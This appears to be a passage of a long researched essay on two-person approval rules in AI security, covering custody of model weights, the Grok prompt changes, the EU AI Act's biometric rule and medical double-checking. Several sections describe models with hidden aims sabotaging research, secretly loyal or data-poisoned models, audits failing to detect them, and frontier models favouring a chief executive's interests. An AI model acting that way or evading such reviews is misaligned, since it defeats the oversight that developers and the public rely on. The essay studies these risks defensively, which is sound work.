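The draft raises the possibility of government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. This would probably improve the screening, but it could also give officials influence over who becomes a custodian. The drafters are unsure how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, or whether California and Illinois privacy laws allow the monitoring they want. They also question how much assurance it provides to have the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its Red Zones.

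### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher called Priya needs a protected model in a second building for a training run. The SL5 draft sets requirements and leaves the procedure to the company. Combined with Anthropic's time limit, they could work as follows:

1. Priya, who has no standing access, files a request that names the model, the destination, the purpose and the time needed.
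2. The software picks two approvers other than Priya. One is a SenL-5 custodian, and the other works in a different team.
3. The custodian phones the second building to confirm that its staff expect the weights. The other approver checks that the training software has passed its tests and carries a valid signature.
4. Each approver uses their own share of a key to approve the request. The permission covers one copy of one model and lasts four hours.
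5. Two custodians enter the Red Zone through a pair of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind them. They copy the weights to an encrypted drive, because the file is too large for the enclave's speed limit.
6. The drive and its decryption key travel separately. Two custodians at the other building load the weights, confirm that the file matches the original and wipe the drive.
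7. The permission expires. Someone who took no part compares the log with the request and checks that only one new copy exists.

The draft requires the custodian's participation, the pair in the Red Zone, the signed software and the encrypted drive. The automatic choice of approvers, the phone call and the final comparison come from good banking practice.

The third step, the phone call, matters most because it gives the custodian evidence other than Priya's written description of the job. If both approvers read only that description, they are in the same position as the three Citibank employees who relied on one screen.

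### Using a model without copying it

An employee who cannot copy a model may still be able to misuse it through the company's own tools. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company before or without public release. The report warns that a model with hidden aims could sabotage the research it helps with, and that a few people with private access to a very capable model could gain power that nobody outside the company knows about.

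Stix and colleagues suggest that developers borrow from the US Air Force's dual control of nuclear weapons and from multi-party authorization in computing. The nuclear rule needs adapting, because a missile crew may never launch a weapon, while a company's staff may send its model thousands of requests an hour. Two people cannot approve every request, but they could approve each person's access to a new model and any large job that changes the model or removes its safeguards. Stix and colleagues want security strong enough that no employee can run a large fine-tuning job (further training that changes a model's behaviour) without monitoring.

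They propose basing the strictness of controls on the results of safety tests. A security research team might get full access to a new model while the sales team gets none. The developer could also limit how much critical code the model writes on its own, and require people to review that code before anyone uses it. These limits would apply to AI systems that use the model as well as to employees.

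An oversight board would have the final say on internal deployment. It could review usage daily, audit permissions and order outside assessments. Stix and colleagues think a developer may need to protect a model's weights to at least RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) by the time the model can replace a top AI researcher.

### Stated practice and checked practice

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was implementing two-party controls. In May 2025, when it introduced a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, it listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which employees needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing weights, and the access expired after a set time.

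The companies' own accounts show that two leading developers consider the rule practical, but they don't show how well it works. An outsider would also want to know how many people can approve a request, how often they refuse and who can override them.

A company can also have a two-person rule without claiming to be secure against insiders. Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's policy deferred stronger protection against insider risk until the company prepared for the next level, ASL-4. They also cited evidence that AI companies were not monitoring internal use of their models at the time. If that was right, an approver had little chance of learning what a colleague did after receiving access.

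Outside researchers have published only cautious statements about what companies do. In 2024, RAND's experts generally believed that many organisations had already adopted many of its measures, especially at the lower levels. RAND's follow-up report stated that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting algorithmic insights. Neither statement shows whether a particular company enforces multi-party authorization, which RAND places at the middle level.

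To check a two-person rule properly, a developer would have to try to break it. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, which would test for insider threats as well as outside attacks. The developer could give one tester an ordinary employee's account and see whether they can reach the weights without a second person. The tester could also send approvers a plausible but false request. Publishing even a brief result would give better evidence that the rule works than publishing another list of controls.

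### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They had not used it for cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

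*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and guessed where the model was located. The guess relied on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's environment. Cal-CSIC, California's cybersecurity centre, wrote in its bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April. It cited reports that three people were involved.

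Despite the headline about a leak, none of these accounts reports that anyone copied the weights. The group used a model running on somebody else's computers. A two-person rule for copying or moving weights would therefore not have applied. Anthropic could also cut off the group's access, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

Anthropic's 2023 proposal was broader, covering systems that host and deploy models. If Anthropic had applied it in the vendor's environment, a second person would have had to approve each new user. That might have stopped the group, provided the system tied each approval to a named person and checked that person's identity at every login. It would not have helped if anyone with the contractor's credentials and the right address could get in, because the group would not have needed approval.

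The number of legitimate users made the problem harder. Anthropic had given access to about 40 companies, and David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought this probably meant thousands of people had access. He called a leak "bound to happen". A keyholder at Anthropic could reasonably approve 40 companies but would know almost nothing about most of the people who work there.

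### The cost in speed

Suppose a developer has 500 researchers who each need to work with the weights twice a week. If two approvers each spend 15 minutes on every request, approvals would take 500 hours a week, the full working time of more than twelve people. Researchers would also have to wait, and approvers facing that many requests would soon start to skim them.

Most of this work is avoidable because, as RAND observed, people who use weights seldom need to read the whole file freely. Researchers can send questions or training jobs through software that makes copying difficult. If the software handles 98% of the work, the two approvers are left with 20 requests a week, which take them ten hours in total, so they can read each one properly.

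RAND's experts argued most about the higher security levels, especially over measures that would harm productivity or collaboration. At SL5, RAND would put security ahead of keeping a service running. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. The SL5 draft would also make it hard to train one model across several sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on physical media.

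A developer in a close race may decide that it cannot accept such delays. But it also loses its lead if a rival steals the weights, and the rival gets the model without paying to train it. The second approval is a small part of the burden, and a developer that finds the air gap too burdensome can still require two people to approve any copying of the weights.

### Executives who can instruct both keyholders

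Both approvers in these schemes usually work for the same company, so an executive can instruct both. The rule therefore constrains a developer's leaders no better than dual control constrains a bank's leaders. Under the SL5 draft, for example, a developer's leaders could remove "send weights to a partner" from the list of commands that need dual authorization.

An internal two-person rule still makes an improper order riskier for whoever gives it. A chief executive who wanted to secretly give the weights to a favoured buyer would have to involve at least two employees, any of whom could alert the board or the police. But keyholders can lose their jobs just for asking how to recognise an improper order. The US Air Force discharged Harold Hering, who was training as a missile launch officer, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

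RAND tries to strengthen the keyholders' position at SL4. The security team would have the authority to refuse compromises that other parts of the company want, and the developer would vet investors and others with influence over the company. These measures help a security chief resist an impatient head of product, but they are weaker against a chief executive who can replace the security chief.

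The oversight board that Stix and colleagues propose could do more, because they allow it to be an outside body or a team in a government agency. In the most serious cases, they would also let a government agency veto certain decisions. The board would be a real keyholder only if the chief executive could not dismiss its members and the computers would not grant access without its approval, since it would otherwise depend on administrators to carry out its decisions.

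A developer could give an outsider one share of the key that decrypts its model's weights, which would be a smaller step than dividing the model so that no single party ever holds all of it. This would resemble the dual key for Thor missiles. The outsider would slow the company down and might learn commercial secrets, and a veto over every training job would be unreasonable. The company could instead require the outsider's consent only to move weights out of its protected sites or change the list of keyholders. Neither should happen often, so a delay of a day or two would be tolerable. An outside auditor would also have to look for copies that the shared key does not protect, because an executive with such a copy would not need anyone's consent.

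## Unapproved changes to the Grok system prompt

An insider who can edit a model's system prompt, which is ordinary text, can change the answers every user gets without touching the model's weights. In 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, blamed two scandals over its chatbot Grok on unapproved prompt changes. It blamed a third, worse scandal on a faulty update.

### February, May and July 2025

In February, users of Musk's social network X noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. According to Euronews (2025), Babuschkin said xAI reversed the change as soon as someone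 flagged it, and he wished the employee had asked him first. xAI evidently relied on its staff to know that they should ask, so a newcomer who didn't know could change the prompt alone.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a long reply about it to someone who had asked about a picture of a dog. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok kept bringing up the theory for several hours.

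xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes". VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the statement. Newsday (2025) reported that the culprit was an employee, but xAI did not name anyone or explain how they got around the review. The company made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

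The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on the 7th, when xAI updated software that feeds into Grok. The chatbot then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour. xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought in outdated instructions about how to interpret users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* that the instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. xAI removed the outdated code, said it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse, and published the new prompt.

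The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the chatbot offline, which must have been at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI said it had noticed bad answers that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least roughly three more hours. A round-the-clock monitoring team whose members could each switch the chatbot off should have been quicker.

### Whether xAI introduced the promised review

On 21 July, sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk asking which checks xAI had introduced since May and whether it had followed a different process for the July update (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). They requested answers by 11 August. The letter shows that two months after xAI's promise, the signatories did not know what the company had done to keep it.

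Outsiders can confirm that xAI published prompts, but not that the running chatbot uses the same text. Publication lets the public complain about a change but not veto it. It also helps only if no other software adds instructions, and xAI says other software did add them in July. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wrote in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publishing the prompts might be a positive step, or might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

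xAI's most important promise was to require review of changes to the system prompt, and only someone with access to its systems can check whether it does. An auditor could test this by asking an ordinary employee to try adding a comma to the prompt without a colleague's approval, much as a developer can test access to its model weights.

### Bad changes that somebody approved

If xAI's account is right, the February and May changes broke the company's rules or customs, and a second person might have stopped both. Babuschkin reversed the February instruction and wished he had been consulted, so he would presumably have rejected it if asked.

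The July update is harder to blame on a missing approval. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* describes it as an attempt to correct what Musk called a "center-left bias" in Grok. The explanation that Engadget quotes doesn't suggest that anyone installed it without permission. If xAI's engineers reviewed the update, they approved a change that led Grok to praise Hitler within a day, and another engineer reading the same code would probably have approved it too.

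Reviewers approve bad changes for two reasons that need different remedies. They may not foresee the effect, in which case they should run the altered model on a few hundred real posts before approving the change. Or they may see the risk and approve anyway, because they or their boss want what the change is meant to achieve. Testing can't fix the second problem, which requires a reviewer who gains nothing from the change and whom its sponsor cannot dismiss.

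Such a reviewer would be hard to find inside xAI. The company owned X, the platform that carried Grok's posts, so X was not an independent check on them. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, acquired xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share offering, Musk can elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. An engineer who refused a change that Musk wanted could therefore appeal only to a board that Musk had largely chosen.

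DiResta proposed that companies disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour because of an executive's decision, a regulator's inquiry or the news. An executive who gave an improper order would then have to publish it or ask employees to hide it, though the disclosure rule would not give anyone a veto.

### Who may approve a change

The basic rule, as for bank payments, is that the person who writes a change may not approve it. A review process like the one xAI had in May is easy to get around if review and installation are separate steps. Colleagues might discuss a change in one program, while any employee with the right password can install a new prompt on the chatbot's server, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

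The rule is much stronger if the system that applies the change enforces it. For a prompt, this could work as follows:

1. The author submits the new text. The system calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters even one character.
2. A second person reads the text, tries it on the model and approves that fingerprint.
3. The server loads a prompt only if its fingerprint has an approval from someone other than the author.
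4. Nobody can edit the live prompt directly.

The fingerprint prevents an author from getting a harmless draft approved and then installing something else. The same separation has to cover the list of approvers and the program that checks the fingerprints, as under Clark and Wilson's rules for banks.

Any employee on duty should be able to restore an earlier prompt without a second person's approval, because two people have already approved that text. A bad prompt installed at 3:15 a.m. would then last only until one employee noticed it.

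*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the documents that companies give their AI agents, including prompts. Its open specification assigns each person the role of Viewer, Editor or Reviewer for a document or folder, and it includes a separation-of-duties rule. Agents can use only versions that a steward has reviewed and published. Such a scheme might have kept July's outdated instructions from reaching Grok if somebody had marked them as withdrawn.

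Sulpovar and colleagues tested their system on 30 questions with outdated documents planted among the current ones. It passed 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for an ordinary keyword search. On 30 questions that is a difference of one or two answers, so the test is weak evidence of how much the approval step helps. The specification also aims to detect tampering rather than prevent it, so it would not have protected people who read Grok's posts that morning.

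### Changes made through training

A reviewer would have understood the February instruction immediately, but even an easily understood instruction can have effects its author didn't intend. The day after the May change, Grok questioned whether the Holocaust had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggested that this might have been a side effect of the change, since the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". The evidence for that wording is weak because it came from Grok itself.

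Training is much harder to review than a prompt, because it changes a model's weights, which people can't read like text. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden adjustment. Nobody could confirm or rule that out by reading the prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a request for more openness about such methods.

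The most serious version of this worry is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. A related summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

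By that definition, Grok 4 was probably not secretly loyal. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Someone who had deliberately trained the model to behave this way could have given the same explanation, and an outsider would have struggled to tell the difference.

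Reviewers cannot reliably detect tampering by reading the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that security tools can flag a change to code, while tampered training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace. They cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. If a training set of a billion documents contained 250 of these, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a one in 400 chance of seeing any of them. The reviewer might also not recognise one, because data that looks innocent can also pass on a trait to a model.

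Questioning the finished model is also unreliable. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained openly available models to favour someone under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from normal ones. Asking a model directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

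Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is more optimistic about current models and guesses that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Part of the disagreement may be about how wide a range of situations the loyalty affects. Auditors have many chances to notice a loyalty that the model always acts on, but a model that acts on it only in rare circumstances may behave perfectly in every test. Banerjee and Aarne also think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf, though they expect this could change soon.

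Forethought recommends that companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, audit the trained model, and prevent anyone from swapping a widely deployed model or its prompt for another. xAI needed the last of these controls in May 2025. Without it, an audit gives no assurance about the model that is running. The author suspects that frontier companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps, but offers no evidence and describes the piece as a rough note.

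A second approver can still help with training if the approval covers more than a description of the change. One person could propose the training run, another could confirm where the data came from, and a third team could test the result without knowing the proposer's goal. The server would then accept only weights whose fingerprint matches that of the tested model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* would apply strict access rules to executives as well, because a model might secretly serve an executive. The approvers also need more independence from one another than working in different teams provides. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insiders at frontier AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research.

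### More changes than people can read

All these arrangements assume that the approver has time to review the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code being added to its codebase. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents did 5.7 days of work for every day a human worked. Even if the human employees did nothing but review, each would have to check nearly six days of work every day.

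A reviewer with four hours a week to approve 40 changes can spend six minutes on each. If AI agents raise the number to 400, each gets 36 seconds, and the reviewer has to either approve most of them unread or delay everyone's work. Anthropic has found that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so there is strong pressure to drop the human step. The company has also reported that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

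People already see very little of what AI agents do inside these companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read at most one in a million of all the records. This figure covers safety monitoring on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and does not measure how carefully engineers read code before accepting it. If a sudden surge produced 5,000 urgent flags, staff reading 50 a week would take almost two years to clear them, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

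AI-written code also creates a loophole in the rule about authors. If the system records Claude as the author, the engineer who requested the change can approve it as the second person, so one human can change the product alone. The system should count whoever requested the change as an author too.

Using another AI model as the approver saves time but may not add an independent check. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so a secret loyalty in the copy that wrote a change would also be in the copy that reviews it. A different developer's model avoids that, but it may still favour whoever it works for. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight frontier models from several developers advised a fictional company on investments in 5,757 trials. The results suggest that the models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. A model that reviews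 changes should therefore report to someone other than the person who wants them approved.

Companies can reserve human approval for the few changes that could do the most damage or disable the other checks. These include changes to the live system prompt, the training data and code, the automated monitors' settings and the list of approvers. Software tests and AI reviewers can handle most other changes.

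Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers, to measure whether the reviewers still catch anything. US airport security already tests its screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.

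## The European rule that two people must confirm a biometric match

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to recognise people from a distance may not act on a match until at least two people have confirmed it. This two-person rule governs what people do with the system's output rather than who may change the system.

### What Article 14(5) requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* forbids the organisation from taking any "action or decision" based on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each person needs the competence, training and authority for the task.

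The rule covers remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data, such as a facial image, with a reference database. Recitals are explanatory notes at the front of an EU law that guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own.

The European Commission's *Biometrics* includes cases in the category such as a broadcaster searching its archive for a public figure's face, or a stadium using CCTV images after an incident to look up the offender. It excludes a face scanner at the stadium entrance that picks out banned supporters, because visitors have to step in front of it. The scanner can therefore wrongly turn a supporter away without two people having checked the result.

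Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* gives the text of the recital, which says lawmakers wanted the extra check because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified. The two people can come from one organisation or more, and one of them can be the person operating the system, so two colleagues on the same shift can satisfy the rule. Under the recital, the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log each verification automatically.

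The supplier can build the check into the software, so that nothing happens until two people have confirmed the match. Article 14 also lets the supplier specify measures for the customer to carry out instead. In that case the two-person rule may be only an instruction to staff, which one person can ignore.

The rule exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. This exemption could remove the check where a mistake does the most harm. Someone whom the police wrongly identify can lose their liberty, which is worse than a football supporter being wrongly banned from matches. The Commission's examples of remote identification include finding a burglary suspect and a terrorist living undercover, which would usually be police work.

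The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the rule from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private company that installs a system in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to comply.

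### A match at a stadium

Suppose a football club's cameras film a man throwing a flare, and the club compares his face with a database of 20,000 photographs. (Whether the club may keep such a database depends on other laws, including data protection.) If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, a man who is not in the database still has about an 18% chance of matching somebody who is. Here the software returns one name, Mr Berg, with a similarity score of 93%. The match could then go through the following steps:

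1. Marta, who operates the system, compares the footage with Mr Berg's photograph and records that they show the same man.
2. Jonas, a supervisor at the club's security contractor, makes the same comparison and records his own answer.
3. The system logs both names and the times.
4. The club bans Mr Berg only if both said yes. If Jonas says no or isn't sure, the club can't act on the match, though it may still act on other evidence, such as a steward who recognised Mr Berg.

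Now suppose Marta calls across the room that it's Berg, at 93%, and asks Jonas to confirm, and he clicks "yes" after four seconds. The log would contain the same two names, and an inspector reading it might see nothing wrong.

### Two people looking at one suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Article 14 requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of this tendency. Awareness may not be enough, because wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group graded about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from about 80% to 20%.

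A more accurate system can make the problem worse. If 999 matches in 1,000 are right, a reviewer who approves everything will almost never be wrong, so they will have little reason to look closely at the one bad match.

A second reviewer helps most when they don't know what the first one decided. Suppose the club's software produces 100 wrong matches over several years, and Marta and Jonas would each wrongly confirm ten of them if working alone. If their mistakes are independent, only one wrong match gets past both. If Jonas instead hears Marta's answer first and accepts it without looking half the time, he passes five of her ten mistakes that way and has a 10% chance of passing each of the other five. Between five and six wrong matches then get through.

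Keeping Marta and Jonas apart would not make their mistakes fully independent. The software has searched 20,000 photographs for the face most like the offender's, so a wrong match is likely to resemble him. That resemblance can mislead both reviewers, much as one confusing payment screen misled three people at Citibank.

### Double-checking medicines

To catch errors, hospitals have long had two nurses verify the patient's details and the medicine before giving certain high-risk drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that these checks range from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the first nurse's answer can influence the second nurse's. A check is primed if, for example, a nurse works out a dose of 5 ml and asks a colleague whether 5 ml looks right. In an independent check, the colleague would work out the dose from the prescription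 without hearing the first answer.

In 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published the most detailed observational study. They watched 298 nurses give about 5,100 doses to hospitalised children, then compared what they saw with the patients' records. Hospital policy required a double-check for about 3,560 of the doses. The nurses nearly always brought in a second person for these, but only 1% received an independent check, while more than 92% received a primed one. For these doses, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

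Where double-checking was optional, the doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. This could mean that people check more carefully when they see a reason to, or just that careful nurses ask for more checks. The study provides almost no evidence on whether independent checks work, because it recorded only 36 of them among the doses that required a double-check. But it shows that a hospital can comply almost perfectly with a two-person rule and get very few independent judgements from it.

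Koyama and colleagues were similarly cautious in their 2020 systematic review, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies did not define independent checking or did not investigate whether staff did it. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports similar findings from reviews, but it also found that double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. Other differences in care might explain some of this association.

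Simulations show how a check can fail even when two people take part. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could still have caught, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. An emergency is a hard test because everybody is rushing, but participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise with planted hazards, completed a median of only one of the seven items on the double-check. Fewer than half checked the dosage, which was the item completed most often.

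According to the review of nurses' adherence, common obstacles include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Stadium security staff would probably face most of the same obstacles on the day of a game.

### Replacing the second radiologist in Sweden

Breast screening is a stronger test of whether a second person is necessary, because researchers can randomly assign women to different arrangements and later count the cancers each arrangement missed. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists.

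The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to reduce that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and on higher-risk images the software also marked suspicious areas.

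An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The detection rates for the whole trial were further apart, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round of screening or within two years of a woman's last round.

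| Outcome | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. The university also highlights a 12% fall in interval cancers, from 93 cases to 82, but this could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arrangement no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did.

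The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but may overstate the benefit. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it also rises if screening finds more tumours that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

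MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can replace much of its second human reading without missing more cancers or raising more false alarms. A likely reason is that a second radiologist adds little on images that almost certainly show no cancer. The software directs the radiologist to the difficult images and also provides a different source of evidence, whereas a second radiologist may make the same mistakes as the first.

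At least one person still read every mammogram, and two people read the riskiest ones. Gommers said in a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

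Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent an examination to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readers did better than conventional reading. The design was closer to an independent check than MASAI's, in which the radiologists knew the software's score, but it saved no work at the first reading.

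Neither result transfers directly to face matching. The second radiologist mainly prevents missed cancers, while the second person under Article 14(5) prevents false identifications and does nothing about offenders the software misses. In the stadium, software has also made the first judgement, and replacing Jonas with another copy of the same program would only repeat that judgement.

### Error and malice

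Nobody in the MASAI trial was trying to hide a cancer, so its results provide no evidence about malice. Under standard reading, a radiologist who wanted to hide one would risk being caught, because a second radiologist looks at every image and might raise the alarm. In the AI group, the same radiologist could clear any examination with a score of 9 or below without a colleague seeing it.

Software's average error rate is a poor guide to how well it would stop someone who can choose the case. If the software misses one cancer in 20, a dishonest radiologist can wait for one of those misses rather than encountering them at random, as an honest one would. An outsider or administrator who altered the software could also affect every examination at once, while corrupting one radiologist affects only the images that person reads.

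Article 14(5) was plainly written to prevent errors, and it is weaker against malice for two reasons. The operator can be one of the two reviewers, so a malicious operator needs only one careless or obedient colleague. The reviewers also confirm only that the match is correct, not that the search was justified. If a company used its cameras to find out which employees had attended a union meeting, both reviewers could truthfully confirm every face.

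### What "separately verified" would have to mean

Article 14(5) does not require the second person to check the match without knowing the first person's answer. On the weakest reading, it is enough for two people to each press a button and for the system to log it. The medication studies suggest that such a check would achieve little.

To get two independent judgements, the club would need Jonas to record his answer before learning Marta's, and neither should see the similarity score before answering. The software could show him the footage beside photographs of several similar-looking men, with a note that the offender might not be among them. He would then have to pick out Mr Berg rather than agree to a name. This takes longer, but a club that investigates a few incidents a month has time for it.

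Evidence other than photographs would help even more. Jonas could check whether anyone used Mr Berg's ticket that day and for which stand. If Mr Berg was at work in another city, a colleague who confirmed this would clear him, even when comparing photographs could not. A "no" from either reviewer should also be final, because officials in Schikora's bribery experiment often gave up their veto after discussing a disagreement.

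Supporters of the provision can argue that a second check takes a few minutes, while a false identification can do serious harm. The provision also requires reviewers with enough authority to reject a match, which should exclude a trainee who is afraid to contradict the operator. Specialists interviewed for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, caution that human oversight is not a complete safeguard. It depends on the overseer understanding the system well enough to notice when something is wrong.

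Enforcement may be the hardest part. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that oversight duties are particularly difficult to turn into requirements a regulator can test, and describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. The club would pass a checklist as long as its log contained two names for every match. An inspector could learn more by planting lookalikes that the first reviewer has agreed to approve and counting how many the second rejects.

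## Who must agree before a model is released

An AI developer in the United States doesn't need approval from any outside body to release a model. Inside the leading companies, the chief executive usually makes the final decision. Several arrangements give other people a say, but most of those people aren't real keyholders, because they can't block the release, the chief executive can replace them, or they depend on the company for their evidence.

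### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

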